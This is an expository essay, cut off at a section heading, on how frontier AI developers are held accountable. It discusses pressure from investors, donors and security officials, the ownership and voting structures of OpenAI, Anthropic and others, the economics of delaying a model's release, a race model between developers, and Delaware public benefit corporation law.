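# Accountability in AI development under pressure from shareholders, political donors and national-security officials

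## What accountability means and who holds power over AI companies

A handful of companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their managers decide when to release a new model, which safety tests it must pass first, and whether a customer such as an army may use all of its capabilities. The best-known frontier developers are American, and at the end of 2026 American law still left many of these decisions to the companies.

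AI companies do not make their decisions alone. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry and want a return. Political donors help elect the people who write the industry's rules. Defence and intelligence officials buy the models and can create difficulties for a supplier that refuses their requests. Any of these groups may reward a decision that is bad for everybody else, and a company is accountable if someone can then make it answer for that decision.

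### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he set out to give it a meaning narrow enough to check. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or sometimes a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition is not specific to it.

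OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation had all of these parts. The company, which makes ChatGPT, was a business controlled by a nonprofit, and it wanted to give that business an ordinary share structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices supervise charities, were the forum. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the discussions with them lasted nearly a year. The officials could have challenged the plan in court, so OpenAI could not simply announce it and proceed.

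Bovens defines consequences broadly, to include fines, vetoes over the decision and public disgrace. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman can often only publish what went wrong and leave the rest to parliament, and outside evaluators who test AI models are often in much the same position. But Bovens holds that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Other scholars thought it enough for the actor to report and the forum to debate. The political scientist Johan Olsen's formula, which appears in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes building the capability to sanction misconduct as well as using it. That matters for AI, because a regulator with no engineers and no access to the models has the power to sanction only on paper.

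Lindberg calls the definition a reinvention of the wheel, and objects that talk of actors and forums blurs the line between accountability and everything else that limits a powerful actor. That is a fair warning for AI companies, since chip shortages, rivals and nervous investors all limit what they can do. The duty to explain distinguishes accountability from these other limits, because a fall in the share price can hurt a company badly without obliging it to justify itself to anyone.

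### Transparency, responsibility and control

Transparency gives a forum the information it needs to judge a company. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to publish a prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that holders of its ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The disclosure is candid, and Anthropic is accountable for its truth because regulators and courts can punish a false prospectus. But publishing it does not make the company accountable for how it runs its business.

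Responsibility, in the sense of a willingness to behave well, depends only on the actor. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they mean it, the pledge is good evidence of their character, but they are accountable for it only if someone could demand an explanation from a founder who kept the money, and act if the explanation was inadequate.

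Control is a much broader concept than accountability. Bovens includes orders, financial incentives and laws among the ways of directing what someone does, and these can all work without anyone hearing the actor's reasons. For instance, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. SpaceX also owns xAI, a rival developer. If the contract allowed SpaceX to take the machines back, SpaceX could slow Anthropic down without asking it to justify anything.

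### What investors, donors and officials can give or withhold

Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an institution answers to several forums, each with its own idea of good conduct, and what pleases one may anger another. AI companies have an awkward form of this problem because some of the parties they answer to have no particular duty to the public.

Shareholders provide the large amounts of capital that developers need, and they want their stake to gain value. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, relays press reports that OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres and has annualised revenue of about $50 billion. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate, so the company has to keep growing, keep raising money, or both.

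Investors can use a company's need for money to influence it without casting a vote. Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion before fees from its first public sale of shares, according to figures in Anthropic (2026). If buyers had insisted on a price 10% lower, the same shares would have raised about $9 billion less. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility of such a discount because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by privately selling non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia makes the chips that AI developers compete to buy, and Google trains competing models, so an investor's interests can extend well beyond the share price.

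Donors want officeholders and laws that suit them, and some favour lighter rules while others favour stricter ones. They can give money to a candidate, withhold it, or spend it on an opponent. US law limits direct gifts to candidates but lets super PACs, political committees that do not coordinate with candidates, raise and spend unlimited amounts. Donors therefore put pressure on companies mostly through politicians. The stakes for companies are still large. In early June 2026, Axios noted, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres, and the White House was considering an order that could make developers show new models to regulators before release. Such proposals give AI companies their own reasons to care who wins elections. Their executives and investors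 may become donors themselves, and would then be applying political pressure as well as facing it.

Security officials want the strongest models on terms they can rely on. They can offer contracts and grant permissions, such as clearance for classified work. They can also penalise a supplier, in the extreme case by barring it from government procurement as a security risk. Pressure from one group can increase pressure from another. Axios suggested that Anthropic's then-unresolved dispute with the Pentagon had drawn attention to the company's public-benefit status and might make investors warier of its stock.

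### Who owns and who controls the developers

Money and votes have come apart at all five of the large American developers.

| Company | Publicly traded in December 2026? | Who owns it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No; plans to list in 2027 | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) | The Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints every director |
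| Anthropic | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Public shareholders, staff, founders (roughly a tenth), partners such as Amazon and Google | Seven founders with 50.1% of the votes; a trust with no financial stake elects most directors |
| Google (Alphabet) | Yes, since 2004 | Mostly funds and other public shareholders | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Yes, since 2012 | Mostly funds and other public shareholders | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |
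| xAI | Yes, as part of SpaceX, since June 2026 | Elon Musk and SpaceX's other shareholders | Musk, through shares with extra votes |

OpenAI's ownership percentages date from its reorganisation and may no longer be accurate, because the company has sold new shares since. Microsoft still gave its stake as 27% in its annual report for fiscal 2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, but a current figure for the Foundation is harder to find. The Foundation controls OpenAI through special voting rights that no other shareholder has, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

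xAI has no separate shares on the market. It merged with the social network X, SpaceX then bought the combined company, and SpaceX went public in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the listing. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, the company warned investors that he would go on deciding shareholder votes and board elections afterwards, and that it meant to use the exemptions from governance rules that the Nasdaq exchange allows a "controlled company". At Alphabet the margin is thinner: Page and Brin have together held only slightly more than half of the votes in recent years.

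Large investors have opposed such arrangements for years but bought the shares anyway. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance scholar Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with several classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This is more likely because the founders whom investors most want to back can dictate terms than because weak shareholders make companies better. A stock-market listing has brought these developers money and disclosure duties but given the public very little voting power.

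### Formal and effective power

Control of a company depends on both formal power, which is what a charter, contract or law permits someone to do, and effective power, which is what they can do once everyone else has responded.

The OpenAI Foundation has formidable formal power. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition critical of the reorganisation, lists among the Foundation's rights the approval of safety and security decisions, up to halting a model's release. If the Foundation's directors wanted to halt a release while a rival was about to launch a similar model, most would be overruling a decision they share responsibility for. Under the October 2025 arrangement, all but one of them also sat on the board of the business, and a second was due to leave that board within a year. The Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025,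 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and would lose value if investors became worried. Employees who hold shares might protest or leave. The Foundation would still have the legal right to halt the release, but outsiders cannot know beforehand whether its directors would risk these consequences. The coalition thought that how OpenAI uses the new structure might matter more than its legal form.

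Anthropic's trust raises a similar doubt. It elects most of the board, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. By contrast, Anthropic's public shareholders cannot win a vote, but by selling their shares they can reduce both the money the company raises from its next share issue and the wealth of every employee with stock. Musk is unusual because his formal and effective power at SpaceX are nearly the same.

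### The costly test

The written terms of a check on an AI company are poor evidence of how strong the check is. A trust deed or safety policy can look solid for years if nobody has had a reason to defy it. A check therefore counts as proven only if it has changed a decision when that required someone to give up money, votes, speed or government favour.

"Changed" means that the decision would otherwise have gone differently. If a developer postpones a model because it is short of chips and then credits its safety policy, it has not shown that the policy changed anything. This is hard to establish because of what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who made it or why. Large companies are no more transparent than ministries. A rule that held when a small contract was at stake may give way before a $90 billion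 share sale, so passing a test is evidence only for stakes up to about the same size. If a check has never been tested when the company stood to lose something by following it, the check is unproven but has not failed.

Accountability can work through deterrence, without any punishment. Bovens's definition requires that consequences be possible, even if the forum never imposes them, and he observes that many actors foresee a bad verdict and adjust in advance. A perfect check would therefore leave no record of punishments. If the OpenAI Foundation went ten years without halting a release, outsiders could not tell whether staff never proposed a reckless one because they knew it would be stopped, every model was safe enough, or the Foundation would never dare to halt one and everyone at the company knew it.

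The test can still tell these apart, because it requires a changed decision, and a decision can change long before anyone imposes a sanction. A memo showing that managers delayed a launch and accepted the lost revenue because they expected the Foundation to refuse it would pass. A comparison of the company's behaviour before and after the check came into force might also pass, and would reveal much more than the number of sanctions.

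The test would still class some working deterrents as unproven. If a check is so old and thorough that nobody drafts the forbidden plan, there is no memo to find, and five very different companies are a weak basis for comparison. That error is probably the better one to risk, because crediting every quiet check would also credit forums that are too timid to act, and a company that wants the credit usually holds the records that could justify it. But it would be foolish to abolish a check only because nobody has yet seen it work.

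## How investors, staff and rivals push towards early release

A company can behave worse than most of its owners would like, even if nobody at the top is especially greedy. Economists and lawyers have explained this in several ways, and each explanation implies a different check.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, start from the fact that shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Some pay extra for fair-trade coffee or an electric car, and they would presumably accept a little less profit from their companies to prevent enough harm. In one example, a company can choose a "clean" policy that earns $100 or a "dirty" one that earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution, so the dirty policy leaves the world $10 worse off than the clean one. A shareholder who values preventing a dollar of harm to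 others at more than about 83 cents of her own money would vote for the clean policy.

Suppose a bidder who cares only about money wants to buy the company. In this invented example, shares are worth $100 under the clean policy and would be worth $120 under the dirty one, and the bidder offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling. She would pay $50,000 to stop the dirty policy, but the company has so many shareholders that the chance of her shares deciding the outcome is one in a million. On average, refusing to sell is therefore worth five cents to her and costs her $1,000. She would have to value stopping the harm at $1 billion before refusing made sense, so she sells, as do the other shareholders.

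A shareholder who sells to the bidder gets the premium whether or not her shares decide the outcome, but her choice affects the harm from the takeover only if they do. In a vote, both the money and the harm depend on the result, so she can weigh one against the other. Refusing to sell is also risky. In the version Hart and Zingales analyse, a successful bidder can force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price, whereas if she sells and the bid fails, she can buy her shares back at $100.

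Nobody has a matching incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up. A well-meaning buyer would pay $120 for shares that are worth $100 once the company is clean, and would rather somebody else did it. Takeovers therefore push companies only towards dirty policies. A board that wants to stay clean can see this, so it adopts the dirty policy itself before any bid arrives, to avoid becoming a target. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

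They acknowledge its limits. American courts now make it hard to force out shareholders on worse terms, and "poison pills", which make a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board agrees, in effect require a bidder to win a vote first. Hostile bids have become rare. Hart and Zingales think some drift survives because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe that their fiduciary duty (the legal duty to act loyally and with care for the company and its shareholders) requires them to maximise the share price.

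The argument also assumes that people feel responsible only for what they decide. Some evidence supports this. In one experiment the paper cites, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call. If shareholders instead refused to do anything they would not want everyone to do, harmful takeovers would be much harder. But so would every other kind of free riding, and free riding is common, which suggests that many people do not follow such a rule.

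A hostile takeover of an AI company is nearly impossible, because founders or a nonprofit control all five of the large American developers. When a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the offer, and Musk had no large group of small shareholders to appeal to. If these companies drift, the cause must be something other than the threat of a takeover.

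### Staff and suppliers with a stake

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published without named authors in 2025, proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both companies limited their shareholders' power but gave large stakes in their future profits to two groups they could not do without, their engineers and the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, gain from growth as any shareholder does, but they can also cripple the company by leaving.

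Start-ups pay in equity because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. An engineer who receives only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, since she earns nothing extra if a reckless gamble succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. Shares that could make her rich make her more willing to take the gamble. An AI engineer also has less to fear from failure than most employees, because rivals are eager to hire her.

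Most of the chapter's evidence comes from OpenAI. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so the staff's holdings had nearly tripled in value. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Outside investors were meanwhile backing away from a planned purchase of those employees' shares. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft. Much of Microsoft's investment is thought to have consisted of credits for its cloud computers, and Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

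This shows that staff and suppliers had the means and a motive to overrule the board, but not that the motive was money. The chapter calls its own account of the episode speculation. Employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because the board had explained itself badly, and they might have done so even if they had owned no shares. It would help to know whether people with large holdings signed sooner than recent recruits with small ones, but the chapter does not compare them.

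Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, argues that a rival can hire a tightly constrained company's talent and put it to work without the constraints, as Matteo Gatti explained in a 2024 review for Jotwell. This argument holds whatever the staff's motives were. Tallarita also expects investors to prefer companies that leave open how far they will pursue profit. Even a perfectly drafted charter therefore can't stop staff and investors from choosing a less constrained company.

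Anthropic's suppliers have become more deeply involved in the company since the chapter appeared. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside its November 2026 stock-market listing already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. AMD, a chipmaker, had promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. Since the shares carry no votes, the suppliers' leverage comes from their contracts, which set the conditions for financing and the consequences of unpaid rent. Zinner rightly cautions that having these rights doesn't prove anyone has used them to press Anthropic.

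The Harvard chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everybody's pay, and such awards usually pay out after three years, when some dangers may still be hidden. Another proposal is for the company to pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds, which it need not repay if it keeps to its social mission. This would work if enough lenders wanted the bonds, but the chapter expresses doubt that they would.

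### An illustration: delaying a model by three months

A numerical example shows how these incentives affect a release date. Suppose a developer has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The developer has a new model that it could sell today or keep testing. All the figures in the table are invented and are in billions of dollars.

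| Month of extra testing | Revenue lost | Cost of lost lead | Total cost to company | Expected harm avoided | Part of that harm the company would bear (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Second | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.4 |

Lost revenue is how much more the new model would have earned that month than the old one. The lost lead is the value of customers who move to a rival and stay there, and it grows as the rival catches up. Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. Each month of testing reduces expected harm by less than the month before, because testers tend to find the worst faults first. The company would bear a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and people outside the company would bear the rest.

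A three-month delay costs the company $6 billion and prevents $20 billion of expected harm. But only $4 billion of that harm would have fallen on the company, so if its managers consider only the company's own losses, they will refuse. They will agree to one month, which costs $1.5 billion and saves the company $2 billion, but not to a second, which would cost the company more than it saves.

For society as a whole, each of the first three months of delay is worthwhile. Even the third prevents $4 billion of harm at a cost of $2.5 billion. This assumes that waiting costs society about as much as it costs the company, which is only roughly right. Part of the company's loss is not a loss to society, because the rival gains the customers the company loses. But the table also leaves out what users lose by waiting for a better product.

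A company that considers only its own finances stops testing when another month would cost more than the company's share of the harm that month of testing would prevent. For society, testing is worth continuing as long as the total harm prevented exceeds the cost. In this example, the developer would have to bear 62.5% of the harm before it chose to test for all three months. Conscientious managers may also count harm to strangers that the company will never have to pay for, and Hart and Zingales think many shareholders would want them to.

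### Computing contracts and the price of waiting

A frontier developer saves much less by delaying a release than a manufacturer that can put off buying materials, because it has reserved its data centres and chips years ahead. Most of the revenue it gives up by waiting is money it was counting on to pay for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, most of it for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the coming year's bill, which doesn't include salaries. The total commitment equals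 about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

Of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic had disclosed a week or so earlier, $213.8 billion came with conditions or rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments.

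Computing costs can change a company's results within a quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's move from a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million to a third-quarter loss mainly to capacity bought at short notice. Revenue growth slowed in the same quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A newly listed company with results like these would find it awkward to tell shareholders that its next model will be three months late.

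Anthropic's contracts make delaying a release more expensive, but the company could still afford to do it. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales after fees, and Mowshowitz's summary of the original prospectus put its cash at $131 billion before the sales. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a pessimistic growth forecast, because too much capacity could leave it unable to pay and too little would send customers to competitors. A developer with the same obligations and less cash would find a delay much harder to afford.

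### Adding a rival

How much losing a lead hurts a developer depends on what its competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where the team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

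In the simplest version nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, compared with letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has just made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

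The teams stop cutting corners when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams, or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. With five such teams, disaster follows four times in five. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

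More information can increase the risk of disaster. With the same two hostile teams, the risk rises from a half to two thirds once they know their own capabilities, and it is also two thirds if they know each other's. When everything is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes more risks when a rival is close behind. This complicates the case for having developers publish what their models can do, because those results also show rivals how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes it harder for the teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

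The model assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release new AI systems every few months and often share the market, so its probabilities should not be taken literally. It does capture the direction of the pressure well. In the model, less hostility or fewer competitors can also reduce the danger, even if no one becomes more virtuous.

The same goes for the three-month example. If the rival also agreed to wait, the developer would lose no lead, and each month would cost it only $1 billion. It would then test for two months instead of one. A third month would still cost the developer more than it saved, because four fifths of the harm falls on other people, so even a reliable agreement between developers would solve only part of the problem. If the rival instead released an equally dangerous model straight away, waiting would prevent less harm, and the case for delaying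 alone would be even weaker.

Hart and Zingales ask in their paper whether it is acceptable to do something bad if a competitor would do it anyway, and they leave the question open. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone, and it tells investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to develop AI that improves itself. Hart and Zingales also argue that competition does not always drive out good behaviour. If competition has already reduced the profit from a dirty policy, shareholders give up little by voting for a clean one. This is less reassuring in AI, where being early may be worth far more than this year's profit.

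### GPT-4o's tests in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google opened its annual developer conference. OpenAI had recently adopted a policy of testing new models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the safety team had only about a week for these tests, and that staff felt pressured to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. One employee told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had nine days for the tests and worked twenty hours a day, and that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness.

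OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the safety staff, speaking for the company, said the staff had completed the tests but had not run them in the best way. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium", just above "low", and the company's policy allowed it to release models with that rating.

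The critics were mostly anonymous, but the two sides largely agree about the timetable and differ over whether it mattered. Nothing in these reports establishes that another month would have changed the decision to launch, and no catastrophe followed. But tests squeezed in before a fixed launch date could have changed that decision only if somebody had been willing to cancel the launch, and the reports give little sign that anyone was. This is one case from a company that was much smaller then, and OpenAI and other developers have since postponed or restricted some releases.

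### When caution pays

The opposing view is that careless companies lose money. Tallarita thinks this is the most promising route for governance inside companies. In December 2023, Board Agenda quoted him as hoping for "an alliance with the profit motive", in which safety becomes profitable.

Commercial pressure can sometimes favour caution. A bank or hospital that builds its systems on an AI model has good reason to avoid a supplier whose products leak data or malfunction, and it can switch to another. Complaints from ordinary users can also have an effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after people complained that it flattered them excessively. Large investment funds have a different reason to prefer caution. They own shares in most of the economy, so an AI accident that damaged a hundred other companies would hurt them even if the developer did well. However,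 these funds have few ways to press for caution because founders control the shareholder votes.

Directors also have more freedom than they sometimes claim. Martin Shkreli, the drug-company executive who raised the price of a medicine fifty-fold, said his duty to shareholders required it. Hart and Zingales reply that he could safely have refused to raise the price by pointing to the damage to the company's reputation, which turned out to be severe. An AI executive could defend a delay in the same way.

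Reputation deters harm best when people notice the harm quickly and can trace it to a particular company, and it works poorly against rare accidents or damage that surfaces years later. In the three-month example, if the company bore 40% of the harm instead of 20%, it would test for a second month but not a third. Legal liability could raise that share further, but only up to what the company can pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In such a disaster, its shareholders' losses as investors would be limited to the value of their shares.

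## Public benefit corporations and who can enforce their purpose

The directors of an ordinary American company can delay a product for safety, but if a shareholder challenges them, they have to argue that the delay will eventually benefit shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can cite harm to other people as a reason in its own right. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. That law gives directors considerable freedom to put the public first, but very few people can use it to make them do so.

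### What the law asks of directors

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The section doesn't rank these or provide a method for weighing them.

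If the invented developer tested its model for three more months, the company would on balance be $2 billion worse off and other people would be spared $16 billion of expected harm. A PBC's directors could wait and cite the $16 billion, or release the model at once because users would benefit from having it sooner. The law would protect either decision equally well. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. If there is no conflict and the charter does not provide otherwise, failing to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, the main breaches for which a Delaware charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages.

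A vaguely worded benefit gives directors even more discretion. Anthropic's 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) reproduces, commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Its stock-market filings now refer to humanity's long-term benefit. A director could use either wording to justify releasing a model early, because the model might speed up medical research, or to justify holding it back.

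Section 366 requires a PBC to send shareholders a statement about its purpose at least every two years, covering the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the relevant facts and the company's own assessment of how it did. But the board picks the standards, and nobody outside the company has to check the statement or even see it unless the charter or bylaws require that. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns shares in the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the PBC form can turn into greenwashing for this reason (*The Punctilio of Humanity*, 2026).

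### What a PBC could have done about Twitter

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to illustrate what the PBC form is for. In April 2022 Musk offered $54.20 a share, 38% above the price just before he disclosed his stake. Gadinis argues that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a forum for public debate, refusing would have breached their fiduciary duties because the offer was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth.

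Delaware courts have let directors of ordinary companies turn down a generous bid if they reasonably believed that shareholders would do better by waiting. But Twitter's directors had advice suggesting that shareholders would not, and they could not reject Musk's bid out of fear of what he would do to public debate. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a poison pill at craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because its directors had adopted it to protect the site's public-spirited culture and could not show that it served shareholders.

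If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC) with healthy public debate as its stated benefit, its directors could have refused Musk's offer because of his plans for the site, or accepted a lower bid from a buyer they trusted more. They would have needed to study the price and his plans properly, and any director who was mainly protecting her own seat would have lost the law's protection. But the statute would not have required them to refuse. Shareholders normally elect a PBC's directors, as they do an ordinary company's, and could later have replaced a board that turned Musk down.

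### Who can sue

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is owned like an ordinary company and has part of a charity's purpose, but the right to enforce that purpose belongs to its shareholders.

| | Ordinary corporation | PBC | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the profit | Shareholders | Shareholders | No private owner; it stays with the purpose |
| What directors must pursue | Shareholders' interests | A balance of shareholders, people affected and a stated benefit | The charitable purpose |
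| Who can sue if they don't | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Mainly the state attorney general |

Under section 367, shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Delaware sets no such minimum for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company, according to a legal casebook on the open publishing platform H2O. In this respect, a PBC's purpose is harder to enforce than the duties of a conventional board.

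To sue, Anthropic's shareholders must hold 2% of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so $2 million would have bought about 20,600 of them. The company was worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), so 2% would have cost about $26 billion. Plenty of pension funds can meet the $2 million threshold, and small shareholders can pool their holdings to reach it. An advocacy group with a rich backer could also buy enough stock, but it would have to do so before the decision it wanted to challenge, because Delaware generally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to have been shareholders when the decision was made.

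OpenAI's shares are not listed, so shareholders who want to sue over how it balances profit against its public benefit must hold 2% of them. That stake is worth about $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported for its latest funding round, and few holders besides the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft are likely to have so much. A listing would cut the requirement to $2 million in shares. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing on 8 June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief told staff to expect it in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In September Sam Altman ruled out 2026 because the company still had a lot to do, including on safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). In December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still considered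 2027 "most likely" (Lichtenberg, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*, 2026).

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce a PBC's purpose. Under section 365, directors must weigh the interests of the people their company affects, but this does not create a duty to those people. Someone injured by a PBC's product can still sue over the injury, as with any company. Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could sue on the public's behalf. The attorney general can do so for a nonprofit, but section 367 requires the plaintiffs in any action to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement to own shares, which seems to leave little room for an official who owns none.

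Shareholders who can sue have little financial reason to do so for the public's benefit, because most of the harm they would prevent falls on other people. A shareholder who thinks the company is already too cautious has a stronger financial reason to sue. Some investors would sue out of conviction, but the law protects directors well, and Latsonas found in August 2026 that Delaware's courts had yet to define what directors must do to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. The other listed PBCs, including the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic, so the PBC form is unproven as a check on companies of its size.

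### How OpenAI became a PBC

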